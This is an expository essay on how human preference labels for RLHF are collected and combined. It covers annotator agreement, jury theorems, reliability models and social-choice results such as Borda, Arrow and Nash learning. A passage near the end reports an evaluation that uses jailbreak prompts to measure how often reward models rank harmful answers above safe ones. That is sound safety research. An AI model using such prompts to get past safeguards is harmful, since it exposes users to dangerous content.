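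Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with the mismatch by supervising annotators much more closely. They collected labels in large batches, gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and trained annotators to agree with the researchers. Their stated goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves.

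After preference training on 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, annotators preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The method also worked on news articles, even though the researchers had done no preference training on them. Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the best model by about five percentage points, but annotators still chose its summaries over the human ones around 65% of the time.

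The researchers' own opinion had replaced the Atari score. This is reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts, because the researchers can read the post and see what the summary left out.

### From one task to any request

Judging took longer as the tasks became more complex. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. Comparing two of its answers took about ten minutes, well over a hundred times as long as comparing two clips of Enduro. The project hired 56 contractors, most with a degree, but the top five supplied about half the data. A few people's habits can strongly influence a reward model trained on such data.

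InstructGPT, from early 2022, was trained on many kinds of tasks instead of one. Many of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. To test whether the model suited people who hadn't helped train it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group also preferred InstructGPT's answers, though it came from the same hiring companies as the first.

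*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant on more open-ended conversations. Annotators talked to the model about anything they wanted and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate sessions they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the developers then treated as the rejected one. The initial dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic chose annotators mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter them by whether their judgments agreed with anyone else's.

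All these projects reported how often people agreed, but the raw percentages aren't comparable, because the 2019 annotators chose among four texts and the later ones between two. The last column below corrects for this by rescaling each figure so that random choice is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style and summaries, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 60% | 47% |
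| GPT-2 cheerful continuations, 2019 | Researchers with annotators | 38% | 17% |
| GPT-2 Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researchers with annotators | 46% | 28% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 46% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with annotators | 77% | 54% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Researchers with annotators | 74% | 48% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Annotators with each other | 73% | 46% |
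| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% | 45% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% | 55% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researchers with annotators | 63% | 26% |

The correction is rough because some pairs of texts are much harder to tell apart than others. Still, the researchers' agreement with hired annotators roughly doubled from 2019 to 2020, while their agreement with each other stayed about the same. Closer supervision is the most likely reason. This doesn't show that the labels improved in any other way, because annotators trained to agree with researchers will tend to do so whether or not the researchers are right.

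In the InstructGPT rows, the unscreened group agreed slightly more than the screened group, which counts slightly against the idea that screening produces agreement. Anthropic's figure is the lowest of those for choices between two texts, and its researchers called it poor. It might reflect how they selected annotators, or people might simply disagree more about conversations than about summaries. Their assistant still improved with training, so a reward model can evidently learn something useful from labels on which people often disagree.

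### The public arrives

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having trained it with much the same method as InstructGPT but on conversations instead of single instructions. The main change was in the setting. The rules of Pong stay the same however well a policy plays, but people who use a chatbot every day learn what it can do, ask for different things and come to expect more, so older labels may no longer reflect what users want. Anthropic had already been collecting fresh labels and retraining its models roughly every week, which helps a reward model keep up with a changing policy, though the labels came from hired annotators, not the public.

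By this point, none of the original conditions held. Dozens of annotators judged responses to an unlimited range of requests, and there was no score to check their judgments against. They were also judging on behalf of users who would change in response to the product.

### Models, programs and users as judges

Since then, developers have moved much of the judging away from hired annotators. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares two responses against written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but the model supplied those for harmlessness. This is far cheaper than paying people to read disturbing text, and it means that people judge how to word the principles for harmlessness instead of judging individual responses. In 2023 DPO simplified the training, but it works on labels from any source, so it did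 not change who judges.

In mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on rewards that a program computes by checking the result. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to develop most of the reasoning ability of its R1 model. No such check exists for general helpfulness, so DeepSeek still used a reward model there, but trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses in which another of its language models had picked the better one. Preference training can therefore proceed without any person comparing the responses, although the judging model has usually learned from human labels earlier.

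Users also judge responses, often without thinking of it as annotation. On Chatbot Arena, a website researchers launched in 2023, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the organisers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also ran A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares how they respond. These tests help the company choose between whole models but don't label individual responses. They measure behaviour, such as whether people come back, which users may never have meant as a judgement of quality.

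It is hard to establish how much human preference labels still contribute to the leading models. In 2023 Meta reported that it had collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models, over twenty times the number in the 2020 summary dataset. Such openness was unusual, and Lambert and colleagues complained that year that developers had published very little about their reward models. The system cards that accompany new models mainly report on safety testing and have not supplied the missing information. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists human feedback among the training methods and mentions that crowd workers select preferred responses. It doesn't disclose how many labels they gave or how much weight those labels had relative to AI feedback. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions data from users and human trainers but doesn't specify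 how much of it, if any, consists of comparisons. Both companies have since replaced these models, and neither card is evidence about the mix of human, automated and AI judgments used to train their successors.

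## The view that labels are noisy readings of one standard

Whoever does the judging, most developers assume that one of the two responses is better and that enough labels will average out annotators' mistakes. It sounds silly to call the 30 annotators who chose the less popular goldfish poem mistaken, but much less silly to say that of annotators who chose a summary of an election story that omits the winner over one that includes it.

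### Why pooling works

The best argument for pooling labels is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Take five annotators who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

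10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 count the possible sets of three and four annotators. So a majority vote of five mediocre annotators is right 84% of the time. Eleven annotators would reach 92%, and twenty-five would reach 98%.

Pooling can also help when each comparison has a single label, if the reward model combines labels from similar comparisons. Suppose careful annotators would choose A over B 90% of the time, and carelessness flips one label in five at random. A then wins 74% of the labels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the fitted gap between the scores falls from 2.2 to 1.05, but A is still ahead. With enough data, flips at a constant rate can't put B ahead unless they affect more than half the labels. This may be why Anthropic's 2022 assistant improved despite the low agreement on its labels.

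### Errors that annotators share

The weak point of this view is its assumption that annotators err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that any influence shared by all the voters, from misleading evidence to an overheated room, can make them err together. Annotators who judge the same comparison read the same two texts, usually under the same instructions, so a fluent, confident wrong answer will fool many of them.

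*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who independently interpret one shared body of evidence, which may be misleading. Adding jurors removes errors of interpretation but can't correct misleading evidence, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose that in one comparison out of five the worse response looks better, and that each annotator picks the better-looking response five times in six. Each annotator is then right 83% of the time on ordinary comparisons, 17% on misleading ones, and 70% overall, as before. But a majority of five is now right only 78% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 80%. On the misleading comparisons, adding annotators lowers accuracy, from 17% for one annotator to 4% for a majority of five.

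A developer can't detect this by measuring agreement. Two annotators in the example agree 72% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did. A developer who assumed independent errors would infer that each annotator is right 83% of the time, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72, but each is right only 70% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups are still more accurate if voters are more often competent than incompetent across the questions they face, but that accuracy levels off below 100%.

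Shared errors seem to be a serious problem when language models are the judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, nine such votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because people also disagreed about many of the pairs. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes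 on a test of pairwise preferences whose right answers were fixed in advance.

### What annotators are for

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the objection that questions of value often have none, and reply that this depends partly on the wording. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union collects preferences, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" collects judgments that could be mistaken. Annotators get both kinds of question, often without being told which kind they are answering.

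*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for designers to listen to annotators. Under *extension*, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge everything themselves. Under *evidence*, annotators know something the designers don't, such as the right dose of a drug or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, annotators represent the public and have some standing to decide, so designers have reason to comply even when they think the decision is wrong.

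Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The examples of evidence include Anthropic's 2022 assistant and the 2022 work of Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind. Anthropic's developers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. DeepMind's annotators checked whether responses broke rules such as a ban on financial advice. Coyne's examples of authority include jury learning, a method in which a developer chooses whose judgments count and in what proportion.

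Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about community opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant expertise | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Which response best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
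| How to check | Compare with the designers' own answers, or annotators with each other | Compare annotators with each other | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers |
| How to combine | One verdict is usually enough | One verdict is usually enough | Keep the share on each side | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

The choice made by the 30 annotators who picked poem B has a different meaning in each column. Under extension, they misjudged what the designers wanted, and under evidence about a fact, they got the fact wrong. If the question is what the community thinks, nobody made an error, and the 30% is part of the finding. Under authority, they were outvoted. The assumption that dissenting labels are errors therefore fits only extension and evidence about a fact.

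It doesn't fit the extension view perfectly either, because designers disagree among themselves. The OpenAI researchers who ran the 2020 summary project often disagreed with each other, so their annotators were extending an average of the researchers' judgments.

Coyne describes three ways a project goes wrong when its designers mix these roles carelessly. In *self-defeat*, parts of the project work against each other, as when a company wants to learn community standards but drops annotators who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds minor cases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects. OpenAI chose contractors who agreed with its researchers but also tested whether they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, which suggests it wanted their independent knowledge. Anthropic wanted independent judgments but discussed hard cases with annotators in a shared chat channel.

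Neither example weakens this view much. Coyne allows that designers may want annotators to track some outside standard, and OpenAI's two tests could be compatible if annotators are meant to do this. The chat channel could also be defended with Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument that discussion ideally makes voters more competent, which can outweigh the benefit of keeping them apart. But annotators who chat with researchers may adopt the researchers' mistakes.

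*Fragmentation* happens when vague instructions leave annotators to choose their own role. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One contractor might apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess at public opinion. The reward model would then fit all their labels as if they had answered the same question. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators agree so little. It's a plausible guess, and a developer could test it by giving different groups of annotators instructions for different roles.

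*Misattribution* occurs when a project's public description doesn't match how the project works. A company might present its annotators as independent judges while training them to agree with its staff, which can make the company seem less responsible for the results than it is.

### Where there is something to get right

Even critics accept that the one-standard view is sometimes a good approximation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels often don't reflect genuine preferences. But they think pooling labels works when annotators understand the question the same way, have stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions, although they don't measure how many do.

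The easiest of these cases, such as sums and code, hardly need annotators. The view is most useful where a right answer exists but only a person can check it, as with a summary that may misstate its source. The annotator's expertise matters a lot in such cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that when voters err independently, the best rule weights each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one expert should outvote five weak judges. Anyone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight.

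### Giving each annotator an error rate

This gives defenders of a single standard their best reply to the complaint that annotators differ. They can put the differences into the noise model. A simple version, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, gives each annotator j a reliability c_j:

P(j chooses y over y′) = σ(c_j × (r(y) − r(y′)))

If the score gap is 1, an annotator with a reliability of 3 picks the better response 95% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0 picks it 50% of the time. The review objects that a single fixed number can't describe a person in every context. Someone might be very good at judging code but very bad at judging poetry.

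A richer approach dates to 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene estimated the true answers and each person's error rates together. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that such methods attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, not ambiguous questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to RLHF. For each possible true answer ("A", "B" or "tie"), its algorithm estimates how often each annotator gives each of the three answers. It guesses the true answers from the current error rates, re-estimates the error rates from those guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. It then drops the ties and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

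On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, this raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so many comparisons that simple pooling would have decided had no clear winner. Huang and colleagues tested their method on twelve combinations of dataset, model and training method. It improved length-adjusted results on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark in all twelve, by 0.06 to 11.7 percentage points.

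Dawid and Skene's approach needs several labels per comparison. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get by with one, because they use the policy's own prediction as a second opinion. If p is the policy's estimate that the chosen response is better, and η is the annotator's reliability, the chance that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the policy gives poem A a 90% chance of being better, but an annotator with a reliability of 0.7 chooses B. Then w is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or 21%, and training puts the other 79% of the weight on the opposite label. The annotator's new reliability is the average w of all their labels. On MultiPref, the method raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%.

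Both methods are clearly useful, and some of the labels that Cao and colleagues' method treated as unreliable had little to do with the prompt. But a language model picks the winners on AlpacaEval 2, so the higher scores don't show that the annotators who lost influence were wrong. Cao and colleagues' method also has a feedback loop, because a person who regularly disagrees with the policy gets a lower reliability estimate, which makes their next disagreement count for less. This is appropriate for someone clicking at random, but it would also discount a careful person with unusual taste. Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds the true reliabilities if the policy's predictions already match the true preferences, and they concede that a badly misaligned starting model could make it treat the wrong labels as reliable.

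*NUTMEG* (2025) shows that older models of annotator error can make good annotators who systematically disagree look like bad ones. Its own model separates the two fairly well by estimating a true answer for each subpopulation, though it is less accurate for the minority, which supplies less data. This approach keeps the noise model but replaces the single standard with a separate one for each group.

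When the data contains only anonymous choices between A and B, there are some differences that no noise model can recover. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a result of this kind. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators prefer poem A, nobody prefers B, and the other 60 have no preference but must choose, so they split evenly. The result is 70 to 30, the same as if 70 people had preferred A and 30 had preferred B. Adding a "no preference" button could separate these cases, which no algorithm can do using the choices alone.

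*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a similar limit for models that estimate both a response's average score and how much its score varies. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either. Here too, the proposed solution is to ask annotators more questions, in this case to estimate how likely each response is to clear two fixed thresholds, such as being acceptable and being excellent.

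### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends that developers divide annotation into separate dimensions and choose a suitable method for each. Experts would judge whether a medical dose is correct, and a sample of the community would report whether a song lyric is offensive. Designers could decide the assistant's tone, while representatives of the public decide whether it should take sides in a political controversy. Even "helpful" would need dividing, since it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Coyne cites experiments in which labels for separate aspects worked better than overall labels.

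This would cost more, and a developer would still have to weight the results to decide, for example, whether a more accurate answer scores higher than a less offensive one. Coyne replies that any single score already contains such weights, hidden in the annotators' overall choices, and that designers, experts or representatives could set them openly instead. But if no set of weights is correct, the jury theorem can't help anyone choose one.

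## The view that training on many people's preferences is a vote

People can want different things without anyone being mistaken, and elections still have to combine their preferences. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of ways to do this. In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that the theory should guide how AI developers handle diverse human feedback. Halpern and colleagues survey much of the work that followed. On this view, a developer who fits one reward model to the labels of people with different values is holding an election, and the loss function is the voting rule, although nobody chose it for that purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) finds the same pattern in auctions and ranking systems, where engineers already build collective decisions into trained models, often "without explicit normative scrutiny".

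### The Borda count inside the loss function

Jean-Charles de Borda championed this rule in eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it. Dividing a response's points by the number available gives its *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof needs an idealised setting. Suppose the developer knows, for every pair of responses to a prompt, the share P(y beats z) of annotators who prefer y to z. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others. The Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over randomly drawn pairs, is then

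L(r) = −E[P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

Now raise the score of one response, y, very slightly. Each comparison with a rival z changes the loss at a rate proportional to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z), the predicted win rate minus the real one. At the minimum these changes cancel out, so for every y

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

Here z ranges over all the responses, including y itself, which counts as a tie. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. Leaving out the tie, as the table below does, changes the scores but not their order. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises, because σ is strictly increasing. So one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo's paper on chess.

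Suppose 100 annotators judge three responses. Of these, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A beats both B and C 55 to 45, but B has the highest Borda score and therefore the highest reward. The fitted scores imply that B beats A 63% of the time, although most annotators prefer A. If the base policy gives the three responses equally often, a tilt strength of 1 makes the policy answer with B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. B's share approaches 100% as the tilt strength grows. But if the developer drops C, which nobody ranked first, A leads B 0.55 to 0.45 and gets the higher reward.

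B is a defensible winner because every annotator ranks it first or second, whereas 45 of them rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Some blandness may be worth accepting in a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer.

A developer can also switch to another rule by accident. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting, because they treat minority labels as noise. A's two narrow wins then count as much as unanimous ones. The fit now ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, which is Copeland's rule, and the winner changes to A.

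### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Perhaps a better rule would avoid such oddities. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, limits how much better it could be. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two voters. Each voter ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and a rule turns these rankings into one collective ranking, also complete and transitive. No rule can satisfy all four of these conditions:

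- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

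The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the 45 annotators who ranked the responses B, C, A move C to last place, so their ranking becomes B, A, C. A's score rises from 0.55 to 0.775 while B's stays at 0.725, so A overtakes B even though no annotator has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

The theorem applies to any method that turns rankings into a single order, including fitting a reward model to them. It doesn't show that all such methods are equally bad, or that their failures are common. One of the conditions can sometimes be dropped with little loss. If the responses differ only in length, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length, an odd number of voters can use simple majority rule without breaking the other three conditions. The theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings and must produce a ranking. A developer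 would have more options if they knew how strongly people felt and could compare one person's feelings with another's, or if they let the policy choose between responses at random.

Independence is also the easiest of the four to question. When 45 people place C between B and A, that is some evidence that they dislike A quite a lot, and the Borda count uses it. But the evidence is weak, because it depends on which other responses were on the list.

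### Who is on the ballot

In RLHF, the candidates are usually samples of a language model's output. These samples often include several versions of the same answer, which can affect the result. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer Y to X, 75% prefer X to Z, and 60% prefer Y to Z. Y's Borda score is 0.60 and X's is 0.575, so Y comes first. Now suppose the model adds a reworded version of Z, and annotators treat the two versions alike. Y's score is still 0.60, but X's rises to 0.63 because 75% of annotators also prefer X to the new version. X now comes first because the model repeated an answer that loses to both X and Y.

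Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other candidate. The two versions of Z would then share roughly the weight that Z had alone, and Y would stay ahead, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

The guarantee also assumes that a tiny change to a response makes only a tiny difference to people's choices, but it can make a large one. In the first example, every annotator ranks B and C next to each other, so they might be two drafts of one answer, yet all 100 prefer B to C. Even if B and C each counted for half as much as A, B would still come first.

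### Losing a unanimous vote

The idealised fit at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response also does at least as well against every other rival, so its Borda score is higher. But a real reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't give each response a score of its own. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can then fail. They studied linear rewards, which score a response by a weighted sum of the numbers that describe it (its features), and training can adjust only the weights.

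Their example has six responses, but four are enough. Suppose 60 annotators score a response as its first feature plus four times its second, while 40 care only about having as little of the first feature as possible. Each annotator always picks the response that scores higher on their own weights.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60 | Score for the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
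| A | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.49 |
| B | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.002 |

The two groups disagree about every pair except C and C′, where all 100 annotators prefer C′. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranks C above C′. The same two weights apply to all six comparisons, and the other five involve much larger differences in features. The fitted model predicts a nearly even split between C and C′ whichever it ranks higher, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

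More flexible reward models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded weights. It also shows that linear rewards satisfy unanimity in an idealised case where the comparisons point equally in all directions and the differences between responses are all the same size. Even then, the fitted reward can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one most people prefer.

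It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. Developers often train the features along with the weights, and in the example above the reversed responses are almost identical. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

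Real labels provide some evidence that ordinary fits contradict people's shared preferences outside constructed examples. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, fitted linear rewards with explicit penalties for contradicting a unanimous or majority preference. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, this produced 16% fewer contradictions, counting both kinds together, than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit. The researchers also found an incorrect value in the 2024 proof, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.

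### Cycles and lotteries

Majorities can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, X, Y, Z; another third rank them Y, Z, X; and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these proportions to show why no reward model can fit a cycle. Each two-thirds majority requires a gap of log 2, or 0.69, between the scores. The gaps from X to Y to Z and back to X must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

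Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed representation of the responses can make this problem worse. A reward model that can't distinguish X from Z has to score them equally, which introduces one kind of error, while a model that can distinguish them introduces another because it has to fit the cycle. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

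How often cycles occur depends on how people's opinions are distributed. By a standard calculation, if every ranking were equally likely, three options would form a cycle about 9% of the time in a large electorate, and cycles would be more likely with more options. But real opinions aren't random, and a cycle among responses that everyone dislikes does no harm.

One way to deal with a cycle is to choose a response at random, using a probability distribution called a *maximal lottery*. When a random annotator compares a response drawn from this lottery with one drawn from any other distribution, the annotator is at least as likely to prefer the lottery's response as the other one. In the cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. If one response beats every rival head to head, as A does in the first example, the lottery always picks it. Adding an exact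 copy of a response doesn't affect the outcome, but adding a near-copy can.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, without scoring each response separately. Two policies then play a game: each writes a response, and the policy whose response people would prefer wins. The developer trains a policy against versions of itself, looking for one that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, a penalty keeps both policies close to the base policy, as in ordinary RLHF.

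### How much people care

Suppose 60 people mildly prefer response y, which is worth 0.1 to each of them, and 40 strongly prefer y′, which is worth 1 to each of them. Each group gets nothing from the other response. If everyone picks their favourite, y wins 60 to 40 under Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries, even though y′ is worth 40 in total and y is worth 6.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

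Siththaranjan and colleagues call the customer's income *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. An annotator's identity, a lapse of judgment or the instructions for a particular batch of labels can all be hidden context. They proved that a Bradley-Terry fit combines all of these by Borda score. The resulting order matches the order by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. Without an assumption like this, no method can guarantee that order, even with unlimited comparisons.

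They also tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. They used "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52% after training on helpfulness labels alone, 4% on harmlessness labels alone, and 25% on both. They then trained a model on the combined data to estimate a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom of the range. This lowered the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

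Labels reflect the strength of people's preferences better when annotators are inconsistent, because someone who barely prefers y will sometimes pick y′, while someone with a strong preference will rarely pick the other answer. Suppose each person picks y with probability σ(η × d), where d is how much more they value y than y′, and η measures how consistently people pick the answer they prefer. η is a property of the annotators and is separate from the tilt strength, which the developer sets. If η is 1, the 60 mild supporters of y pick it only 52% of the time, the 40 others pick y′ 73% of the time, and y′ wins with 58% of the labels. Once η exceeds about 16, the mild supporters pick y consistently enough that it wins again.

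Inconsistency in people's choices isn't always enough for a minority's stronger preferences to prevail. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by much more. With η at 1, the 70% supply just over half of all labels in favour of their option, so it wins however strongly the other 30% prefer theirs. Under a bell-curve assumption about the comparisons, the paper also shows that the standard fit gives people less weight the more certain their choices are.

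They also show that if tastes vary symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. They propose a loss that aims only to match the majority's choices. On simulated people modelled on real users, this loss reduced disagreement with average preferences from 12% to 8%. But tastes are not symmetric in either the 70% and 30% split or the Pell Grant case.

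Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. If each annotator labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

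(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.5 when η is 5. The proof uses an example in which a small minority loves one response and a majority slightly prefers every other response to it. With the right group sizes, each response in a pair is equally likely to be chosen. The labels are then no more informative than coin tosses, so no method can use them to find the response that the minority loves.

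For large η, the worst-case results are roughly as follows.

| Method | Free to leave the base policy | Must stay near the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one label per annotator | At least η/2 | At least η/2 |
| RLHF | Between η and η²/4 | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |

RLHF does so badly in the exponential case because annotators mostly compare each of two responses, a and b, with a third, c, which the base policy almost never produces. The trained policy has to stay near the base policy, so in effect it must choose between a and b. Their scores mainly reflect how each compared with c, and can rank a and b in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared responses come from the base policy itself.

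The proof for Nash learning is short. Its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For an annotator to whom one response is worth u and another is worth v,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − kv), where k = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

This holds because σ has a slope of 1/4 at zero and flattens on either side. Let u be the value of the Nash policy's response and v the value of the best policy's response. The left-hand side averages at least zero over annotators and responses, so a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least k times the best possible average. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4k), which equals the lower bound above.

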